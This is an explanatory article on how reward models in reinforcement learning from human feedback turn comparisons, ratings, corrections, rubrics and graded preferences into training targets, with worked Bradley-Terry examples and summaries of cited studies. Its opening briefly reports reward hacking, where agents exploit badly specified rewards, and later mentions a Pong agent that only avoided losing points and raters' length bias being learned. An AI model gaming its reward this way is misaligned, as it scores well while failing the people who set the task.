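# How reward models turn different kinds of feedback into training targets for reinforcement learning

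## How feedback becomes a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. In the standard setting, a designer writes the function that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well. There is no obvious way to score a household robot, for example, or a program that answers questions in prose. Agents that optimise a badly specified reward often find loopholes and score highly while failing at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A reward model replaces the hand-written function with a learned one, usually a neural network, trained on people's judgements to score behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises those scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

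In principle, a person could supply the reward directly, one number for each action. But this would take too much human time, since reinforcement learning systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what their agents did and used a function learned from those judgments to score all of it.

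In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had a trainer reward an agent as it played Tetris. The agent learned to predict the trainer's rewards and picked the moves it expected to earn the most. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with independently introducing learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled this method up to deep networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Work on summarising text then brought it to language models and, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), established the template still in use, which is to collect preferences, fit a reward model and optimise a policy against it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the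 dominant forms of supervision for language models wherever no program can verify the answer.

### The parts

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It takes a state of the environment and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. With a language model, the policy is the model, the state is the prompt, and the action is the answer.

A policy at work produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short stretch of one. People often judge segments because whole trajectories can be long: the raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each reply. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it:

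R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action and r is the reward function. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count less. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In the simplest treatment of a language model, the whole answer is a single action, so the return is the answer's score.

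The reward model replaces r. It conventionally outputs one number for a response. Some recent ones, which *RightDiff* (2026) groups as generative reward models, write a critique or judgement before stating a preference.

The reward model is itself trained by supervised learning, which means fitting its predictions to known labels. The training target is what the model has to predict, and the loss, which training lowers, measures how bad its predictions are. In most feedback formats, the target is different from the reward, because people don't label answers with the reward they deserve. When a person says which of two answers is better, for example, the model has to predict that choice. It does this by computing a score for each answer, and that score is the reward.

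### One judgement from start to finish

For example, the current reward model scores two answers to the same prompt, giving A 1.2 and B 0.4. Both answers are accurate, but only A is complete. A person reads them and prefers A.

To learn from this choice, the training procedure needs a feedback model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with a given reward in mind is to give each possible response. The usual assumption for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores. The current reward's gap of 0.8 gives A a probability of 0.69. A reward that scored both answers equally would give A a probability of 0.50, and one that swapped the two scores would give it 0.31. The person chose A, so the choice supports the current reward over the other two.

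Maximum likelihood makes this weighing systematic. Among all the reward functions that the network can represent, it picks the one under which the feedback that people actually gave was most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum, which is the form that training software expects:

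loss(r) = − Σᵢ log P(feedbackᵢ | r)

With natural logarithms, the choice of A adds 0.37 to the loss under the current scores, while a choice of B would have added 1.17. The loss is larger when the scores made the judgement less likely.

With several judgements of the same pair, the loss starts to measure how strong the preference is. Suppose ten people compare A and B, and seven prefer A. The total loss is 6.93 when the scores are equal and 6.11 at the current gap of 0.8. At a gap of 3 it rises to 9.49, because so large a gap makes the three votes for B very unlikely. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.70, the share of people who preferred it. If all ten had chosen A, the loss would keep falling however wide the gap grew. The usual way to limit the gap is regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, which Christiano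 and colleagues applied to their reward networks.

The network uses the same weights to score all prompts and answers, so an adjustment that raises A above B also shifts the scores of similar answers. This allows a few thousand judgements to yield a reward for behaviour that no person has seen, but mistakes also spread in the same way.

The argument also applies to feedback other than comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues write the general loss as a sum over queries, where a query is what the person responds to and a label is the response. Each term depends on the reward only through the values it assigns to the labels the person could have given.

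After training, the feedback model is no longer used. The reward network takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. The policy generates new answers, the network scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward network and the policy can also train at the same time. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted and trained on the predicted rewards, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward network trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

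The reward model learns to predict judgements but is then used to train a policy, and accurate predictions on the judged examples do not guarantee that it will guide the policy well. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

### How much noise to expect in a choice

People misread, get tired and click the wrong button, so their feedback doesn't always match the reward they have in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes a rationality coefficient, β, in its general model of feedback to express how closely the two match. In this model, a person picks one option from a set, and the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × the reward of that option). At β = 0, every option is equally likely and the feedback carries no information about the reward. As β grows without limit, the probability that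 the person picks the best option approaches 1.

In the running example β multiplies the gap of 0.8:

| β | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Many implementations leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that setting β too high did a lot of harm in simulated navigation tasks, while setting it too low did little. A high β models people's choices as nearly error-free, so the learner treats mistakes as real preferences. Suppose the true reward for A is 0.8 higher than for B, and the person picks B by accident. With β = 1, the true reward still gives that pick a probability of 0.31. With β = 5, the probability is 0.018, so a single mistake nearly rules out the correct reward. The researchers recommend erring on the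 low side when no good estimate is available. They also argue that β should differ by format, since answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration.

β cannot be estimated from choices alone, because doubling β while halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Ghosal and colleagues added a calibration round in which people gave feedback according to a reward that the experimenters already knew. Four such rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, were enough for a useful estimate. When a network learns from one feedback format and nothing fixes the scale of its scores, a wrong β mostly stretches or shrinks them. The error matters more when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior belief about the reward or a second feedback format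 that trains the same network.

A single coefficient also models human error crudely. It implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the probability of preferring A from 0.69 to 0.67 and caps it at 0.95, however large the gap.

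### Why the parts are replaceable

Only the feedback model depends on the form of the feedback. Jeon and colleagues' recipe for a new format is to identify the options the person giving feedback was choosing between and what each option implies about behaviour. The probability and the loss then follow from the general formula. The network and the algorithm that trains the policy can stay the same.

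In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward networks on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They used the same six-layer network design and the same reinforcement learning algorithm for each kind, in ten simulated environments. They used a squared-error loss for numerical feedback and the comparison loss for judgements that one thing was better than another. They also used the comparison loss for demonstrations, by pairing each one with random behaviour and labelling the demonstration as better. A program generated all of the feedback from a known reward, so the experiment shows that all six kinds can be used in this setup, but not how well real people would provide them.

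The reward network and the reinforcement learning algorithm can also change. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 crowd workers and tried several reward network designs with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Every combination ran, but some performed poorly. On one task with a simulated hopping robot, where 100 marks expert performance, the same type of reward network trained on the crowd's labels led to a score of 87.1 with one algorithm and 1.8 with another. The second algorithm scored 95.1 on the same task with the hand-written reward, so the problem was its combination with the learned reward. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite work in which reward models that had learned alongside one policy could fail to train a new one. The parts can be swapped because their inputs and outputs match, but each new combination still needs its own test.

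The separation still has practical advantages. Developers can use ordinary supervised learning tools on the reward model and test it before any policy trains on it. The policy can also learn from large amounts of unlabelled behaviour.

### One opinion in five formats

The same opinion, that A and B are both accurate but only A is complete, can reach the reward model in quite different forms. The ratings and weights in this table are invented for illustration.

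| Format | What the person supplies | Training target | Role of the current scores, 1.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "A is better" | The choice of A over B | The gap of 0.8 gives that choice a probability of 0.69 |
| Graded preference | "A is slightly better" | One grade on an ordered scale | The gap should match "slightly" rather than "much" |
| Rating | 8 out of 10 for A, 6 for B | The two numbers | Each score has to predict its own rating |
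| Correction | An edit that supplies what B lacks and turns it into A | The edited answer over the original | The gap of 0.8 again, with the edit as the winner |
| Rubric result | Accurate: both. Complete: only A | A weighted total: with weights 0.6 and 0.4, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.6 | None, if the total itself serves as the reward |

The rubric row follows the formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds the results. A rubric can therefore produce a reward without being fitted to preferences, but something still has to judge whether each answer meets each criterion.

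The two scores order A and B correctly and predict the comparison reasonably well, but they are far below the ratings of 8 and 6, so a squared-error loss against those ratings would penalise them heavily. A comparison constrains only the difference between two scores, so it doesn't show whether A is excellent or only the better of two poor answers.

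## Pairwise comparisons

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

### From a choice to a gradient

The model gives each answer a weight of exp(score). The probability of choosing A is A's share of the total weight:

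P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

In the running example, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give weights of 3.32 and 1.49, so A's share is 0.690. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) leaves only the gap between the scores, Δ = r_A − r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The formula follows from a simple model of how people disagree, set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024). Every answer has a fixed true score. Each person adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of people who pick A is σ(Δ). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. The two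 models give similar probabilities in the middle of the range. For a score gap of 0.8, both the standard logistic distribution and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.6 give a probability of 0.69.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted probability and the label μ, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B:

loss = −[μ log σ(Δ) + (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ)]

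For the choice of A, this is −log 0.690 = 0.371, as before. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus the label:

d loss / dΔ = σ(Δ) − μ = 0.690 − 1 = −0.310

Since the gap is A's score minus B's, the derivative is −0.310 for A's score and +0.310 for B's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises A and lowers B with equal force. The force depends on how surprising the choice was:

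| Gap before the update | Probability of the choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs that the reward model already confidently orders the same way as the human label have little effect on its training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a form of implicit hard-example mining. Pairs that it orders the opposite way have the most effect, and the human labels for some of these pairs will be wrong.

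When many people judge the same pair and 75% prefer A, the average gradient is σ(Δ) − 0.75. It reaches zero at Δ = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, so the current gap of 0.8 is too small. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of preferring A, which depends on the share of people who prefer A and not on how strongly they prefer it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For language models, the network that computes the scores is usually a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the final hidden state into a single number.

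The shared network is essential because there are so few comparisons per answer. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of rival chatbots, which is enough to estimate each chatbot's score separately. In reward modelling, an answer usually appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come mostly from judgements of similar answers. Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the score gaps predicted by such a network converge to the true gaps as comparisons accumulate. Their error bound is loosest when one answer is much better than the other, so they advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

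### Labels on whole segments

When people compare clips of an agent's behaviour, the label covers many steps but the reward function has to score each one. Christiano and colleagues bridged the difference by adding up the predicted rewards within each clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σₜ r(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) − Σₜ r(s²ₜ, a²ₜ))

The loss is the same as before. If the sums are 1.2 and 0.4 and the person prefers the first clip, the gradient pushes up the reward of every step in that clip and pushes down the reward of every step in the other, each with a strength of 0.310. Leaving the sum undiscounted means assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

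A single label does not show which steps made the preferred clip better. If that clip has four steps, rewards of 0.3 on each step fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 on the first step and zero on the rest. Only other comparisons can distinguish between these possibilities. If a robot stumbles in many losing clips, while its ordinary steps appear equally often in winning and losing ones, the training updates to the ordinary steps' rewards roughly cancel and the updates to the stumble's reward add up. With few comparisons, or with events that always occur together, each step's contribution remains uncertain.

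Shorter clips make it clearer which actions the rater preferred, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip and less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. On the robotics tasks, performance fell when the researchers used single frames instead of clips, and they estimated they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derived a similar trade-off for an algorithm that trains a policy directly on segment preferences. Their error bound worsens when segments are too short or too long, and the results of a small experiment were consistent with this.

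Reward models for language models usually score the whole answer as one action, so they don't need to sum rewards over several actions. But a preference for a ten-paragraph answer still doesn't show which paragraph led to that preference.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so if people only compare answers to the same prompt, all the scores for that prompt can shift by a constant without changing the loss. For example, a reward model could add 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtract 50 from the score of every answer to another. A score of 1.2 for a recipe and 0.4 for a legal summary therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better answer. The constant for each prompt depends on the network's design and regularisation, but the comparisons provide no evidence that it is meaningful. Some reinforcement learning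 algorithms are more sensitive to this constant than others.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would set these constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially where the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. A program supplied their labels, though, and people may find it much harder to judge whether a recipe is a better answer than a legal summary.

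For agents that act over many steps, the free constant can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The problem disappears when all episodes have the same length. Christiano and colleagues did remove variable-length episodes, although their stated reason was that an early ending reveals information about the task. They also rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

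Perfectly reliable comparisons leave even more about the rewards undetermined, because they reveal the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should take the safe action. But a person who always prefers the higher reward ranks the outcomes as win, safe, lose in both cases. Human inconsistency helps because the share of people who choose each option carries information about distance. It helps less when the gaps are large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the win to the safe outcome 99.988% of the time at a gap of 9 and 99.998% of the time at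 a gap of 11.

The selection of pairs also limits the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the distinctions the model can learn depend on whether the rejected answer comes from the current policy, an earlier version, an adversarial generator or a human writer. Because A and B in the running example are both accurate, a thousand pairs like this one would teach a reward model about completeness but nothing about accuracy.

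### Ties and wrong labels

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, since its probabilities for A and B add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues let their raters say that two clips were equally good and labeled these pairs μ = 0.5. The gradient is then σ(Δ) − 0.5, which is 0.190 at the current gap of 0.8 and pulls the scores together until they are equal. When raters said they could not compare two clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

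Labeling a tie as 0.5 is a workaround, because ten people who all call a pair equal then have the same effect on the loss as five who choose A and five who choose B. A fuller model would give "equal" its own probability. Statisticians have had such models for decades. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) cites a 1986 version for ordered responses, of which better, equal and worse are the simplest case.

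Random labelling errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, but one label in ten is flipped by accident. A then receives 70% of the recorded votes and still scores higher, but the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. However, the reward model learns errors that raters share as if they were real preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias, the tendency to give longer answers higher scores, among the weaknesses of these models. If raters favour long answers regardless of quality, the reward model will learn to favour them too.

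A mistaken choice is especially disruptive when the better answer is obvious. If the reward gap is 5 and the rater picks the wrong answer, the gradient under the plain Bradley-Terry model has a size of 0.99, nearly the largest possible. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random reduces it to 0.11, because the model then allows for occasional wrong choices. The right error rate to assume depends on the rater, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that ignoring the type and degree of a rater's irrationality could lead to poor inferences.

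### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips for between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The agents trained on these comparisons did not receive the true reward, which was used only to measure their performance. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on the true reward or on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

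With 700 labels per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which guided the robot better than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

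The Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on the program's labels, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

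The method also worked on a task that had no reward function. The researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using programmed labels. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was especially harmful, because the reward model learned only from early behaviour and gave poor guidance once the policy changed. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. In the robotics tasks, where the scale of rewards varied widely, training on comparisons worked much better than training on each clip's true total reward. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

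These results showed that comparisons could train deep networks affordably. They are weaker evidence about human feedback, since each human-label curve came from a single run and the researchers supplied the labels for the backflip and for two of the eight robotics tasks. The experiments also didn't test whether the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose.

### Whether the order is enough

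The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how often people will prefer answer A to answer B. Picking the better answer only requires ranking the two correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a looser goal called order consistency, which means that the learned reward r̂ should rank any two answers the same way as the true reward r.

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

A reward that puts every pair in the true order may widen or narrow the gaps between the true scores, but the same answer still scores highest. A model that closely matches noisy labels will also provably match the true order on most pairs, if the labellers are usually right.

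Many models can meet this goal, including an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two separate examples, labelling the preferred answer "win" and the other "loss", and trained a classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. The classifier's raw output f, before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. For one pair the loss is:

loss = −log σ(f_A) − log(1 − σ(f_B))

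With outputs of 1.2 and 0.4, the two terms are 0.263 and 0.913. The second is large because the model gives B a 60% chance of winning, but B lost. Adding 100 to both outputs would now greatly increase the loss, so the outputs can't be shifted freely by a constant. But an output of zero still doesn't mark a fixed level of quality. Every prompt supplies as many wins as losses, so the classifier learns how an answer fares against typical rivals for the same prompt. The best of several poor answers can therefore score well.

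The researchers compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six base language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model provided the labels in place of human raters, with enough added noise to make between 5% and 38% of them wrong. To test each new reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt, then scored that answer with the existing reward model. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the noise increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

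Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order, so it is a suitable test of the theory. Reinforcement learning also depends on average rewards, which the order doesn't determine. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5, which beats always giving the middle answer. If the learned reward keeps the same order but values the best answer at 1.5, the first policy averages only 0.75, which is worse than always giving the middle answer. The experiments are good evidence for using classifiers when labels are noisy and the reward model selects among finished answers, but they don't show which loss gives the better reward for training a policy.

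The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) repeats the finding that classifiers can do better with noisy labels. Other recent work instead makes the prediction more detailed. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The predicted preference for A is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. A more flexible distribution can have two peaks, for an answer that some people love and others dislike. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. The two started from different language models, so the new loss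 may not account for the whole difference.

### Whether people add up rewards

Under the standard model, people judge a clip only by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the agent started and where it ended up. For example, in the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, an agent that starts five steps from the goal might take two steps towards it in one clip and two steps away from it in another. The rewards in both clips sum to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most viewers would presumably prefer the first clip.

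Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret(clip) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* is the expected return from a state under the best policy. Q* is the expected return if the agent takes the action shown and then follows the best policy. At the start of the example, V* is −5. A step towards the goal keeps the expected total at −5, so its regret is 0. A step away costs 1 and leaves the agent six steps from the goal, for a total of −7 and a regret of 2. The second step away adds another 2, bringing the total regret to 4. Negative regret replaces reward in the logistic formula, so the probability of preferring the first clip is σ(4 − 0) = 0.98.

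The two models also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins and brings a high reward. The standard model predicts that people will favour the clip with the win, while the regret model predicts that they will favour the clip with the better decision, whatever its outcome. Knox and colleagues proved that if people compare clips by regret, any reward function that fits an unlimited number of their comparisons has the same best policies as the true one. The standard model has no such guarantee, as the examples of the gamble and the penalty per step show.

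To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught online workers the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was about 0.57 for regret, 0.54 for summed reward and 0.50 for guessing. Regret describes people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

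The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when trained on small sets of preferences. When the researchers divided the data into ten parts or fewer, both models led to near-optimal policies every time. The standard model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without this batch, its policies did worse than random ones.

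Regret takes a lot of computation, because V* and Q* depend on the reward function being learned and change with every update, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains why the simpler method often works anyway. If people judge by regret and the training procedure assumes summed reward, the network learns the negative of each step's regret, called the optimal advantage. In the grid, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score therefore still behaves optimally.

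How well a preference model fits people's choices depends partly on how researchers collect the feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught one group to compare clips by summed reward and another to compare them by regret. Each group's preferences then fitted the model it had been taught more closely than an untrained group's did. When people were trained in one game and tested in another, the summed-reward training carried over but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Rewording the question, without any training, also had a significant effect in some settings.

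A more basic objection is that people may not know what the best behaviour would be. Assmus and colleagues propose that viewers extrapolate from the policy they are watching. Their model scores a clip by adding its total reward to the return that this policy would go on to earn. Like regret, this favours an agent that is approaching its goal, but it doesn't require viewers to know the best behaviour. Their algorithm beat its rivals in most settings in simulated robotics and language-model training, though this is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for their account of human judgement.

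The dispute matters much less for language models that give single answers. Knox and colleagues show that the two preference models are equivalent when both segments start in the same state and run to the end, and the environment involves no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The two models could still differ in long conversations or multi-step tasks, where people might judge part of the work before it is finished. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret to train a language model directly, without a separate reward model, on the argument that people judge an answer against better ones they imagine.

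### Preferences that form a cycle

Any single score implies that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A group can break this rule even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose that C is a third answer, shorter than the others but better written, and that three people rank the answers as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
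| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people compare answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. To predict these two-thirds majorities, the Bradley-Terry model would need the score gaps r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A to each equal ln 2, or about 0.69. But the three gaps always add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.693, which more data or a larger network would not lower, while a model that predicted the true shares would reach 0.637.

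A model that takes both answers as input together can fit the cycle. For example, it can place the answers on a circle instead of a line. With A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, let the gap between two answers be 0.80 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. All three gaps are then 0.69, and the predicted probabilities are two thirds. The distributions over ratings in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* can also produce cycles, as some sets of dice do. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. But all three have an average rating of 5, so a reward based on the average would again fail to represent the cycle.

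Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, and a pairwise model doesn't supply one directly. Sun and colleagues, citing Munos and colleagues (2023), note that maximising an Elo-style score can differ from producing the answers people prefer. Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats choosing answers as a game between two policies. It looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives A, B and C equally often.

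How much this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences form cycles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states flatly that people's preferences are not transitive, but an occasional cycle among close answers would do little harm, because giving those answers equal scores would be nearly right. Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence, though accuracy on benchmark pairs does not directly test for cycles. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for two 27-billion-parameter reward models from the AI company DeepSeek, a Bradley-Terry model that scores each answer separately and a pairwise model that reads two answers together. Across four benchmarks, the pairwise model averaged 69.0 and the Bradley-Terry model 68.6. Without the one benchmark whose questions are known to have leaked into training data, the pairwise model averaged 62.9 and the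 Bradley-Terry model 64.3. Reading both answers together brought no clear gain on these benchmarks.

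## Graded preferences and rankings

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so developers can also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters to choose between two answers and then mark their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

Grades can also reveal the order of two answers that nobody compared with each other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Raters can also provide more information by ranking three or more answers.

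### Margins, weights and soft labels

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to discard the grade and train on the direction of the preference alone. Developers who keep the grade usually adjust the Bradley-Terry loss in one of three ways. Here Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score:

Margin: loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

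Scaled: loss = −w log σ(Δ)

Soft label: loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The developer sets the margin m, weight w or soft label p by hand for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists typical values. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the margins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the soft labels are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The weights are for a three-grade scale and are 3, 2 and 1.

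Suppose a rater calls A significantly better than B when the current gap is 0.8. The margin loss is −log σ(−2.2) = 2.305. The scaled loss is 3 × 0.371 = 1.113. The soft-label loss is 0.95 × 0.371 + 0.05 × 1.171 = 0.411. These totals have different minimums, so their sizes say little about which loss has more effect. The gradients are more informative. A negative gradient widens the gap and a positive one narrows it:

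| Grade | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | −0.900 | −0.930 | −0.260 |
| Better | −0.769 | −0.620 | −0.160 |
| Slightly better | −0.550 | −0.310 | −0.060 |
| Negligibly better | −0.310 | (no weight) | +0.040 |

Training on the soft label for "negligibly better" narrows the gap between the two rewards, because the label's probability of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of 0.62 and the current gap is wider.

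The three losses also behave differently at wide gaps. At a gap of 5, the gradient for "significantly better" is −0.119 with the margin, −0.020 with the weight and +0.043 with the soft label. The margin keeps widening the gap long after the plain loss would have almost stopped. The weight triples the plain loss's gradient but hardly changes the gap at which it fades. The soft label pulls the gap back towards 2.94, where the predicted probability is 0.95.

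Weights also change what a score gap means. Suppose 75% of raters call A slightly better and 25% call B significantly better. With weights of 1 and 3, the two groups balance and the fitted gap is zero, while the plain loss would give a gap of 1.10. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but the gap no longer predicts how often people will choose A.

The evidence for using grades in these ways is mixed. The margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers were easier to tell apart. The final model matched raters' choices on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones, where guessing would give 50%. Raters agreed with one another less on the close pairs. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its benefit shrank with scale.

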